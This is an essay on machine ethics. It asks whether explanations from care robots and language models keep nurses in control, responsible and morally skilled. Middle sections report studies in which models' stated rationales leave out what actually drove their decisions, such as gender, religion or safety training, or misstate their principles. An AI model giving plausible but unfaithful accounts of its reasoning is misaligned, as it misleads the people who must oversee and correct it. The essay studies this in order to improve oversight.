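# Explanations, human agency and the loss of moral skill when machines make moral decisions

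## The argument and where it comes from

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and philosophy that aims to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they decide what to do. The usual examples are self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and robots that care for patients. These machines make choices that can hurt people or go against their wishes, and nobody can write down in advance the right choice for every situation they will meet. An automated moral decision is any decision with moral stakes that a machine makes, or that a machine recommends and a person then formally makes. The term covers a car's decision to swerve by itself as well as an order of treatment that software proposes and a doctor signs off.

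People object to machines that make moral decisions because they may decide badly, but another objection applies even to machines that decide well. If a machine settles the moral questions on a hospital ward, the nurses and doctors may lose control of the decisions and responsibility for them, and in time forget how to make them. Some authors reply that explanations can prevent this. In this debate, an explanation is information that helps a person understand why a system gave a certain output. They argue that a person who has an explanation regains control, stays responsible and goes on using her own moral judgement.

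### What machine ethics tries to build

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, distinguish two properties that people confuse when they speak of ethical machines. A machine is ethically aligned if it behaves in a way that is at least ethically acceptable. A cash machine that does not cheat its users is ethically aligned, and it needs no moral thought of its own because its designers did the thinking when they set its rules. A machine has a capacity for ethical reasoning if it can process information to solve an ethical problem. This weak sense of "reasoning" requires neither consciousness nor an understanding of why the problem matters. Machine ethics, as they use the term, tries to give machines ethical reasoning in order to make them ethically aligned.

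Two medical examples show where ethical reasoning begins. Suppose a system watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar and offers insulin whenever the level reaches a fixed threshold. The inference is hard, but the moral part is trivial because the system only applies a rule it was given. A care robot that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described in 2006 has to do more. It must work out from examples when the duty to protect a patient's health outweighs the duty to respect her autonomy, so that staff or the robot may give her medicine paternalistically, for her own good. Cave and colleagues don't give details, but suppose a patient refuses her evening dose. Someone must decide whether to accept her refusal, try to persuade her, or override her. A nurse used to make that decision, but now the robot either makes it or recommends an answer to the nurse.

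On this account, machines need ethical reasoning only under what Cave and colleagues call moral complexity, where ethicists cannot state a general principle specific enough to apply mechanically and the possible situations are too varied to list. A nurse who follows a clear rule exercises little judgement, so she loses little if a machine follows it instead. But the care robot is worth building only because no such rule exists, and it therefore takes over the decisions that called for her judgement.

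### The worry about human agency

Human agency is a person's capacity and willingness to judge, decide and answer for what is done. Cave and colleagues fear that ethical machines will weaken people's capacity to make moral judgements, their willingness and ability to use it, and their willingness and ability to take responsibility for the results. These losses would look different on the ward. A nurse may no longer be able to tell whether a refusal comes from fear or from a settled wish. She may still be able to tell but not check, because the robot has already produced an answer. Or she may check, disagree and let the answer stand because she thinks the decision belongs to the robot. A remedy for one of these failings may not help with the others. For example, telling her why the robot recommended an override could improve her judgement without making her more willing to answer for the outcome.

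Cave and colleagues use the "automation paradox", which the journalist Tim Harford wrote about in 2016, to explain how such losses would come about. A machine that relieves people of a task can leave them badly prepared to do it themselves when they have to. Harford identifies three parts to the problem.

Automation can hide incompetence while it is working. A driver with a navigation device may have no sense of direction, and nobody will notice until the device fails. Similarly, a nurse with poor judgement may pass for a good one as long as the robot's recommendations make up for it. The harm could be greater where the robot decides alone, because new staff might never develop the sensitivity needed to tell when to intervene. This is called never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training.

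Automation also erodes skills that people already have. Moral skill is the practised ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, judge it and act on the judgement. Moral skill erosion is the loss of that ability through lack of practice, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Cave and colleagues infer that moral reasoning is a skill because it is taught to children and in professional training such as medicine. To support the claim that unused skills fade, they rely on Harford's example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded poorly to a stall. They are right to conclude only that there is a prima facie reason to expect the same of moral decisions, because the crash is one accident and concerns flying. Having to learn a skill also doesn't show that people lose it through disuse, since most adults who learned to swim as children can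 still swim after years without practice. Experiments are needed to find out whether moral judgement fades when people don't use it.

The cases that a machine refers back to people are also likely to be stranger and more tangled than average. A well-designed care robot would deal with ordinary refusals and alert a nurse when a case went beyond its training. A nurse who has had no ordinary refusals to practise on would then face one that would test an experienced colleague, possibly at short notice. (In a self-driving car, the notice could be a fraction of a second.) This assumes that the robot detects its own limits, which Cave and colleagues can only hope for. If it does not, the nurse has to notice without an alert that the recommendation is wrong, which takes the skill she may have lost.

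This strand of the argument links a loss of skill to danger for patients. Without it, a defender of automation could dismiss hidden incompetence and out-of-practice judgement as unimportant, much as few people mind that they can no longer work out a square root by hand.

People may also shift responsibility to the machine. A person is morally responsible for a decision if she is a fitting target of praise or blame for it. People hold full moral agents responsible, and Cave and colleagues expect that the more a machine resembles such an agent, the more people will be tempted to blame it. If a hospital formally assigned responsibility to a robot, the nurses might feel "off the hook" and would have less reason to maintain their own judgement.

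In the bleakest scenario that Cave and colleagues describe, machines first do well at simple tasks in care homes and schools. Police officers and town planners then start taking advice from more sophisticated machines. As the record of success grows, they delegate more of their decisions, until the machines work at a level that no human can follow. Life improves in many ways, but people have used their moral faculties so little that they might not know what it would mean for the machines to fail. Cave and colleagues present this as an extreme case and do not estimate how likely it is. The scenario extends the automation paradox to failures that nobody would detect, because people would have lost the standard to judge by.

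### The reply from explanations

Explanations are already part of Cave and colleagues' case for machine ethics. They point out that human morality is partly a practice of asking one another for reasons. Someone who hears why a decision seemed right can challenge it, come to accept it, or demand an apology. For a machine to have a place in this practice, its users need a reason explanation, which states the considerations the system relied on as counting for or against an option. The explanation must also be faithful, at least to some degree, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output rather than a just-so story.

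How much trust depends on reasons varies from system to system. If a program only selects patients for one cancer treatment, and deaths and illness go down, people have grounds to trust it even without reasons. A program that managed every treatment decision in a hospital would have to rank groups of patients against each other. People disagree about which ranking is good, so results alone could not justify trusting the program, and trust would have to depend heavily on its reasons.

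Cave and colleagues also see risks in machine explanations. If a machine can produce convincing moral explanations, malicious users could exploit it to talk people into accepting serious wrongs. And where a decision affects very many lives over a long time, the only explanation people could follow might be as crude as what an adult tells a small child about a moral question, which would make it hard to hold anything to account.

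Speith (2024), a researcher at the University of Bayreuth, is more hopeful. In *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, he defends machine ethics against a list of risks, many of which he takes from Cave and colleagues. In a single sentence on agency, he warns that machines with moral capacities may correct people's moral mistakes and thereby support their incompetence. Taken literally, this covers incompetence that the machine hides, but not the erosion of moral skill. To illustrate the benefits of machine ethics, he suggests that people may reach moral solutions with a machine just as they reach mathematical ones with a pocket calculator. But a calculator also spares its user mental arithmetic, which she is then likely to do less well without one. Anyone who accepts the comparison as a case for the benefits should therefore accept that it also points to a loss of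 moral skill.

Some replies do not need explanations. Speith gives the field the modest goal of making machines' behaviour morally more desirable, even if only slightly. A defender can add that machines with this goal are not meant to replace human decision-makers, and that the law could keep them out of areas where they would. Cave and colleagues themselves consider rules confining automated moral reasoning to low-risk settings.

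Neither measure is likely to do much against the automation paradox. A busy ward may not use recommendations as their designers intended, and a nurse who confirms every recommendation unread is no longer deciding, even if she signs the form. Confining machines to low-risk decisions could make matters worse, because beginners can practise safely on those decisions. If the robot deals with all the mild cases, a nurse who must decide the grave ones alone is in the position that Harford's paradox describes.

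The argument therefore depends heavily on explanations. Speith writes, "Explanations let humans (regain) control over a situation", and infers that people remain responsible and uphold their agency. (Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith had worked out the link between explanations and responsibility at length in 2022.) The idea has some appeal on the ward. A nurse who knows only that the robot recommends an override can only guess whether to obey or refuse. If she learns that the robot recommends it because of the danger of missing a single dose, she can weigh that reason against what she knows about the patient, who may have missed a dose last week without harm or asked for a different drug.

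Speith cites *The ethics of algorithms* (Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues, 2016) for the claim about control, but it gives that claim limited support. The paper maps a debate, and its abstract warns that severe consequences can follow when people's understanding of the ethical implications of algorithms lags behind the algorithms' design and operation. That is a good reason to want understanding, but it does not follow that whoever understands a decision controls it. A survey of arguments also cannot show that explanations restore control.

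Speith answers the worry about agency without mentioning skill, but he also suggests that machines which explain their solutions might improve people's individual decisions or educate them about morality as a whole. If so, a nurse could learn something from every recommendation the care robot makes. A more cautious defender would claim only that explanations slow the loss of skill among staff who already rely on the robot too heavily.

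### The argument in five steps

Put together, these claims make the following argument.

1. An explanation of an automated moral decision gives the person who receives it control over that decision.
2. Whoever has control of a decision remains responsible for it and keeps her agency.
3. Moral judgement is a skill that people keep up by practice.
4. Deferring to machines removes the practice.
5. Explanations keep the person judging, and so slow the loss of the skill.

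Steps 1 and 2 concern a single decision, namely who is in charge of handling this patient's refusal tonight and who is responsible for it. Steps 3 and 4 concern what happens to a nurse over months or years. Step 5 has to connect the two, but it does not follow from the earlier steps. A nurse might read the robot's explanation, find nothing wrong with it and confirm the override. Even if she had control and is responsible, she may have exercised hardly any judgement, and if most of her evenings go like this, her skill will fade. Conversely, a student who goes through the robot's explanations a week later has no control over the decisions and no responsibility for them, but may still learn a good deal. The claims about control and responsibility could therefore be true while the claim about skill is false, or the reverse.

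Step 4 depends on what deferring means. Moral deference is adopting a moral judgement because another person or a machine made it, without grasping the reasons for it. A reason explanation doesn't necessarily end deference, because a person can receive reasons without grasping them. The nurse may defer to the explanation just as she would have deferred to the recommendation alone. She is then open to overreliance, which is following a machine's output when it is wrong.

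The word "slow" in step 5 also needs a point of comparison. A test could compare three wards with equally experienced staff: one with no robot, one with a robot that only gives recommendations, and one with the same robot that also gives explanations. After a year, the staff of all three would decide a set of new cases without help. If the ward with bare recommendations did worse than the ward without a robot, that would be evidence for steps 3 and 4. If the ward with explanations did better than the ward with bare recommendations, that would be evidence for step 5, even if it still did worse than the ward without a robot. Marking the answers would be difficult because some philosophers hold that certain moral dilemmas have no single correct solution, so the examiners would have to choose cases on which competent judges agree. The argument needs only to show that explanations are better than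 bare recommendations, but a hospital that has not yet bought the robot would want to know how the ward with explanations compares with the ward that has no robot.

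## Kinds of explanation and what each tells a person

On a ward where the robot explains its recommendations to nurses, the explanations could take very different forms. The screen might show a row of numbers, a statement of what would have changed the result, a short list of considerations for and against, or a fluent paragraph. These forms differ in how well they help a nurse notice that a recommendation is morally wrong.

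Suppose a patient with early dementia refuses her evening heart medicine because it makes her dizzy at night. The robot recommends giving it to her anyway, mixed into her food. Its software used five facts from her record: the drug, two doses missed this month, her refusal, her diagnosis and her age. The diagnosis decided the outcome, because the software gives almost no weight to a refusal from anyone with dementia. In this case that is a moral mistake, because the patient understands what she is refusing and has a sensible reason for it. The nurse knows the patient well but does not know how the software reached its recommendation.

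### Four explanations of one recommendation

A feature attribution scores each input by how much it moved the output. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record and runs each through the system. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the real record most, and presents the weights as the explanation. SHAP, another popular method, averages how much each input adds when it joins different combinations of the other inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that both methods assume a linear structure, meaning that the inputs' contributions add up.

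The nurse might see +0.4 for the diagnosis, +0.3 for the drug and −0.1 for the refusal. She learns that the diagnosis mattered most, but not how. It might have counted for a legitimate medical reason, such as patients with dementia being less likely to report chest pain, or it might have cancelled her patient's refusal. A sum shows the second case poorly, because the diagnosis would then matter only in combination with the refusal.

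A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. A program searches for records that resemble the patient's but lead to a different recommendation, and usually picks one that differs as little as possible. On the ward, the explanation might read, "Without the dementia diagnosis, the robot would have recommended accepting the refusal." This should make a thoughtful nurse suspicious, though it can be read in the same two ways as the number. Usually, more than one change would have reversed the recommendation. If a clean record of doses would also have done so, the program might show only that, and the nurse would check the medicine chart without considering the diagnosis.

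A reason explanation would set out the considerations and their roles: the danger of another missed dose counts in favour of giving the medicine, and the patient's refusal counts against it but carries little weight because she has dementia. The nurse can then see the mistake, because a diagnosis doesn't settle whether someone can decide about one medicine on one evening, and the nurse has just heard the patient give a reason for refusing.

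Reason explanations are harder to produce. If programmers built the system to weigh duties explicitly, they can read the considerations and their weights directly from it. If the system is a neural network, they have to build a simpler model that works with reasons and explain that model instead. They fit it to the network's behaviour in similar cases, much as LIME fits its weighted sum, so the reasons it gives are reliable only insofar as it matches the network. A usable reason explanation also leaves out minor considerations, because nobody at a bedside can read hundreds of them. Some philosophers nevertheless think that reason explanations are the kind best suited to questions of responsibility.

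The last kind is the written rationale of a language model, a system that generates text piece by piece. When asked for an explanation, the model generates one the same way it generates any other text, either before its answer (researchers call this a chain of thought) or after it. The rationale could match the reason explanation above word for word. The model could also write that two missed doses have put the patient at risk and that her safety outweighs some dizziness, without mentioning dementia. The nurse would probably find this second version easier to follow than anything else on the screen, but it would completely hide the mistake.

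### Explaining a decision and justifying it

That paragraph could be a decent argument for giving the medicine even if it were a false account of how the robot decided. Explaining how a decision came about is different from justifying it. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) draws on a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton, for whom a justification shows why a decision is good, whether or not it describes how the system reached it.

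Explanation and justification differ most clearly in reinforcement learning, where software tries out actions and gradually settles on those that earn the highest total numerical reward. If the care robot learned its behaviour this way, then "overriding the refusal maximised the expected reward" is a true explanation. Knoks and Slavkovik regard such an answer as uninformative and deny that it is a real justification. It would justify the override only if the reward tracked what matters morally, and the nurse wants to know whether it did. A hospital lawyer, on the other hand, could write a sound defence of the override without knowing how the software works.

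Philosophers draw a related distinction between normative reasons, which are facts that favour an act or count against it, and motivating reasons, which are the considerations the decider relied on and may be false or beside the point. A machine's motivating reasons can mean the information that moved its output towards or away from an option, without implying that the machine is aware of anything. Suppose a colleague gave the patient both of the "missed" doses and forgot to tick the chart. The missed doses are then among the robot's motivating reasons, but they are not normative reasons because no doses were missed. The patient's dizziness is a normative reason against the medicine, but the robot could not use it because nobody had entered it in the record.

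A moral decision calls for both kinds of explanation, because a decider can do the right thing for bad reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because it makes her look good. The donation may be right, but she has not responded to the situation as it deserves. Likewise, a robot might recommend accepting a patient's refusal tonight because the ward is short of staff. The nurse would agree, but if she heard only good arguments for the recommendation, she would not know that the robot will override the same patient tomorrow, when more staff are on duty. She needs the motivating reasons to foresee that, and the normative reasons to see that the decision should not depend on staffing.

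Someone who knows the patient and has some idea of what matters can often supply the normative reasons herself, but she has to get the motivating reasons from the system or from people who have examined it. In *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, Aijaz (2024) lists lack of explanation as one of five grounds on which people may contest a moral machine, and argues that someone who knew the machine's information and goals would still not know its intentions.

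A normative explanation says why an act is right or wrong, or why a fact counts as a reason at all. Knoks and Slavkovik, who work in metanormative theory, the study of what morality has in common with other domains concerned with what people ought to do, treat these as two separate explanatory tasks. Overall verdicts, such as that an act is right or forbidden, follow from contributory reasons, each of which counts for or against the act without settling the matter. If you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and see a child drowning on the way, the child's danger explains why you should break the promise. Your promise is still a reason even though it is outweighed, which explains why you feel that you should apologise to your friend. Similarly, when overriding a patient really is right, her refusal still counts for something, and the nurse may owe her an honest account afterwards. A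 reason explanation that listed only the considerations in favour of overriding her would leave that out.

A moral theory explains why a fact is a reason in the first place. A utilitarian might hold that the refusal matters because people who lose control over their treatment are worse off, while a follower of Kant would appeal to the patient's dignity. Both can accept the same explanation of tonight's verdict, so the nurse and the robot's designers can agree on what to do without agreeing on a theory. The theory becomes important when the software counts something the nurse considers irrelevant, such as the price of the drug. Somebody then has to argue about whether price should count at all, because listing more reasons won't settle the dispute.

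These distinctions also show why some machines are poorly suited to giving reasons. Ordinary reinforcement learning combines everything good or bad about an action into a single number, and nobody can tell from it how much was due to health and how much to autonomy. Knoks and Slavkovik find a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues more promising, because it gives each value its own reward and ranks the values, which makes it possible to speak of separate reasons. But the ranking is the same in every situation, and the care robot was worth building because the balance between health and autonomy changes from case to case. A robot that always ranked health first would override a refusal for the smallest medical benefit, and one that always ranked autonomy first would let a patient die because of a misunderstanding.

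### Testing whether the stated reasons did the work

A rationale can mention all the right considerations and still misdescribe how the system reached its decision. Researchers can't yet read a large neural network's motivating reasons directly from its internals, so most tests of a rationale's faithfulness change the input and check whether the output changes as the stated reasons imply.

Some tests look for influences on a model's decision that its explanation leaves out. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with two good qualities. In 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and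 age, but never gender.

Matton and colleagues turned this idea into a measure. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a person's wealth or a patient's symptoms, and rewrites the question with one concept altered or removed. The concept's causal effect is how much this change shifts the distribution of answers from the model being tested. They also record how often that model's explanations present the concept as an influence. The model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between these two quantities across all the question's concepts, so a score of 1 means that its explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effect.

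On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The samples are small and the uncertainty is large (the range for Claude's medical score is 0.01 to 0.59), so these scores are weak evidence for ranking the models. One medical question resembles the care-robot case. A young woman who has collapsed and appears to have an eating disorder refuses further treatment, and the model must choose her long-term care. Claude's explanations cited her refusal 96% of the time although it had little effect on the answer, so a nurse reading them would have concluded that the refusal weighed heavily. The explanations never cited her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect.

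A model can also score well even though its explanations leave out what matters most morally. GPT-3.5 scored best on the social-bias questions, yet its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often concealed the apparent influence of safety training. For example, GPT-4o declined to choose between a rich man and a poor man and said the question was ambiguous, but it often chose one of them when the researchers removed the mention of wealth.

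Newer models also leave influences out of their explanations. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on job, loan and university applications, using pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. They looked for attributes that shifted a model's decisions but that it rarely cited as a justification, meaning in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped. They found at least one such attribute for every model. In hiring, most effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points, with five models favouring women and five favouring applicants with Black-sounding names. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other,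 without citing religion as a factor in either.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair, and they concede that some altered applications may have differed in more than the intended attribute. The effects are also modest, so most individual decisions would have been the same without them. However, the method detected 85% of the preferences that the researchers had secretly planted in a model. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned demographic facts far more often than the others, but in loan decisions it sometimes mentioned them only to call them irrelevant. On the ward, an explanation that called a patient's diagnosis irrelevant could mislead a nurse more than one that didn't mention it.

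An explanation with omissions may still be useful if it helps people predict what the system will do next. Mayne and colleagues built their test on this idea. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible:

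(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%, because they have removed 30% of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than a different model's explanations of the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about that model. However, for each of the ten models whose rates Mayne and colleagues list, about 6% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

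The explanations helped least with moral questions. The average score was 6.0% on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, against 42.8% for predicting diabetes. In one dilemma, four men would die if the car drove on and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, though anyone who believed its stated principle would have expected it to drive on again.

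This result is not enough to conclude that models explain moral decisions worse than other decisions. Mayne and colleagues consider it consistent with earlier work by Matton and colleagues, but all three models in that earlier work scored higher on social bias than on medicine. The low figure comes from one set of dilemmas, and if a model's answers to them are unstable, even a perfect explanation could not make them predictable. Mayne and colleagues checked two models and found that instability accounted for only a minority of the failures, but they pooled all subjects rather than checking the moral dilemmas separately. The predictors were also language models, and an explanation might help a nurse more or less than it helped them.

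In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models six classic moral dilemmas and had other models grade the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. About 86% of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. For most models, the stage of the stated reasoning matched the stage of the chosen action fairly well. A few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, argued from high principles but chose actions that the graders placed at lower stages.

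This mismatch between reasons and choice may not be incoherence, although Kasat and colleagues treat it that way. Kohlberg graded people's reasons and thought that someone at any stage could choose either side of a dilemma, so an action alone is weak evidence of a stage. Agreement between reasons and choice also doesn't show that the reasons produced the choice. For the ward, the more useful finding is that the tone of the answers varied little, from a runaway trolley to stolen food. If a model appeals to dignity and rights whatever the case, a nurse learns little from those words about why it reached its decision about her patient.

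When a language model says it rejected an option because a fact was missing, a researcher can test that explanation more directly by supplying the fact and asking again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with small open models and factual questions, such as which film's director died later. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one experiment with three models and 387 questions, cases where only the missing fact changed the choice were about 3.6 times as common as cases where only the irrelevant sentence did. With six options instead of four, the difference was no longer statistically reliable. In a pilot, nearly a third of the specific claims that a fact was missing were about a fact already in the text.

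A nurse could try a version of this. If the robot's rationale is that nobody has explained the risks to the patient, she can explain them, record that she did, and ask for a new recommendation. If the robot now accepts the refusal, the stated reason probably affected its recommendation. If it doesn't, the result is less clear, because the robot may have had other reasons that were each enough for an override. Rastogi's questions also had no moral content, and a missing date is much easier to supply than a missing consideration of justice.

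### When the reasons are plausible but not the real ones

Suppose the nurse gets the rationale about missed doses and the patient's safety, when the decision actually depended on the diagnosis. The rationale is still of some use, because she can judge its argument on its merits, as she would an argument in an anonymous note. If the patient had been in real danger, the argument might even have been right.

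But she is then assessing an argument and learning nothing reliable about the robot. She looks at the chart, finds two missed doses and agrees, perhaps more readily because the paragraph is well written. The explanation doesn't mention the robot's disregard for patients with dementia, so she doesn't check for it. Without an explanation, she would at least have known that she didn't know the robot's reasons. The next evening, a patient without dementia refuses the same drug after missing the same number of doses. The nurse expects an override and is surprised when the robot accepts the refusal. If she complains that the robot gives too much weight to missed doses, the engineers may change a setting that wasn't at fault.

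Careful reading would not protect her, because a single false rationale can look like a true one. The loan decisions about religion were each defensible on paper, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers compared applications in bulk. A hospital can likewise run several hundred past refusals through the robot with and without a dementia diagnosis, count the overrides, and check how often the rationales mention the diagnosis. This finds only the influences that somebody thinks to test, and it doesn't show whether they are legitimate. If the robot overrides patients with dementia more often, someone who understands both dementia and the worth of a refusal still has to judge how much of the difference is justified.

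## Whether an explanation gives a person control

Suppose this time the nurse sees a faithful explanation on the screen. The robot recommends hiding the medicine in the patient's food because its software gives almost no weight to a refusal from someone with dementia. She sees the mistake. But if the only button on the screen is "Confirm", or if kitchen staff have already stirred the crushed tablet into the soup and sent it up, she understands the decision without controlling it. Step 1 of the argument, that an explanation gives its recipient control, is therefore false if it means that an explanation is enough. Explanations could still add a good deal of control when other conditions are met. To test that, we need to know what control is.

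### Control that follows reasons

The best-known definition of control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and diplomats demanded that people keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that select their own targets, but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that a person can be "in the loop" without controlling anything that matters. For example, someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but has neither the information nor the options to steer it.

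Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their view on an account of ordinary action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this account, a person controls what she does if the process that leads her to act is her own and would let her recognise strong reasons to do otherwise and respond to them. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble on the street may recognise every reason to help and still be unable to leave the house, so she lacks control in this sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the account to people and machines acting together, and arrive at two necessary conditions for control.

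The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. A good record is not enough to meet it, because the condition also covers what the system would do if the circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that correctly distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. The care robot has the same defect with patients who have dementia. Even when it is right to override such a patient, the robot would have recommended the same thing if her refusal had been sensible.

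Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. On the ward, the engineers may know that the software discounts some refusals but assume that a nurse will catch the bad cases, while the nurse knows that she will have to answer for the override but assumes that the robot weighs refusals as she would. A faithful explanation can fix this by showing the nurse how the software treats refusals. This is probably the best case for step 1.

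An explanation helps less with tracking. If the robot does not respond to a refusal, telling the nurse so will not change that. However, the system that has to respond to reasons includes both the nurse and the robot. If she reads the explanation and rejects the recommendation, the two together have responded to a reason that the robot alone would have missed.

The definition leaves open whose reasons count, so they may be those of designers, managers or legislators, and they may be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon to gain an advantage has meaningful control over it, which is why he is culpable. If the hospital's managers deliberately gave refusals from patients with dementia a low weight to save staff time, the robot may be under their control while the nurse has none. One could object that saving staff time is not a relevant moral reason here, and Santoni de Sio and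 van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about such things. The argument about explanations concerns the people who used to make these decisions themselves, so it requires control by the nurse in particular.

### What a person needs besides understanding

Joshua Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, calls explainable AI "a necessary input to meaningful human control". In his view, explanations allow people to justify what they do in morally important situations, being able to justify it makes responsibility possible, and responsibility gives them control. Suppose the nurse follows the robot's recommendation and the patient's daughter asks why. "The computer recommended it" would not justify the decision, but if the nurse knows the robot's reasons and has found them good, she can offer those reasons.

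This is persuasive when the nurse has only the robot's output to go on. In other cases she does not need an explanation. If she rejects the recommendation, she can justify that by the patient's dizziness without knowing anything about the software. If she examined the patient herself and reached the same conclusion as the robot, she can give her own reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow for control at a distance, by a commander who knows in which circumstances a weapon behaves as intended and uses it only in those circumstances. He needs to understand well what the weapon can do, but he does not need an explanation of each choice of target. So control requires some kind of understanding, and an explanation of tonight's recommendation is only one source of it. Using Brand's inference to support step 1 would also make the argument circular, because he derives control from responsibility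 and step 2 derives responsibility from control.

An explanation may be necessary for control but far from sufficient. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that a person oversees a system effectively only if she has causal power over it, epistemic access to what is going on, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Explanations contribute directly to epistemic access, but they don't help much if a nurse is too exhausted to act on what she reads, or doesn't care.

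The nurse needs the authority to override the robot. If every departure from its recommendation requires a consultant's signature, and the consultant has gone home, her objection will change nothing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe operators who are in a double bind because they have a duty to secure an outcome but no power over the process that produces it. An explanation would make this nurse's position worse, since people could blame her for having known. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, say that systems should be designed so that a person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control them.

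The person who checks the machine's explanations needs time to do it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of human control, which turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. If twenty patients on a ward refuse something in an evening and she spends three minutes reading and checking each explanation, she spends an hour away from the patients.

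She needs the medical and moral competence to judge what she reads, and she needs a real alternative. If the ward stocks no other drug and nobody is free to sit with the patient and talk it over, rejecting the override may only exchange one bad outcome for another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study in which people oversaw a drone that crashed, participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings concern how people felt, but they suggest that taking away someone's options can also weaken her sense of understanding the situation.

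The explanation must also be one she can use. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) recommends giving explanations while the system is deciding and tying them to the operations that control it. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked nine doctors and five teachers what they would do with the information in an explanation, and collected 60 different actions, such as opening a patient's record or phoning a pharmacist. Some of these were only changes of attitude. One doctor who wanted to see the model's variables tried to think of something to do with them, and settled on trusting the application more. Such an explanation makes a person more comfortable with a decision without changing it.

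### Measuring the human share

How much of an aided decision belongs to the person can be put in numbers. Douer and Meyer start from the premise that meaningful control requires a person to make some causal difference to the outcome. They call her share in it causal responsibility, which is separate from praise and blame. Where a machine gives a yes-or-no recommendation and a person then chooses, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, define the share as

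Resp(X) = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's output. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(X) is how uncertain an observer would be about the nurse's choice if he knew only how often she makes each choice. H(X|Y) is how uncertain he would still be after seeing the robot's recommendation. The ratio is therefore the share of his uncertainty that remains after he sees the recommendation. It is 0 if the recommendation determines her choice and 1 if seeing it doesn't reduce his uncertainty at all.

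Suppose the robot recommends overriding half of all refusals and accepting the other half, and one nurse always follows it. Her choices are evenly split, so H(X) is 1 bit. But anyone who has seen the recommendation knows what she will do, so H(X|Y) is 0, and her share is also 0. This would be true even if she had read every explanation in full.

A colleague throws a ten-sided die for each patient and does the opposite of what the robot recommends whenever it lands on one. Her choices are also evenly split, so H(X) is again 1 bit. But an observer who has seen the recommendation now expects her to follow it with a probability of 0.9 and to depart from it with a probability of 0.1:

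H(X|Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

By defying the robot one time in ten, for no reason at all, she has acquired a share of 47%.

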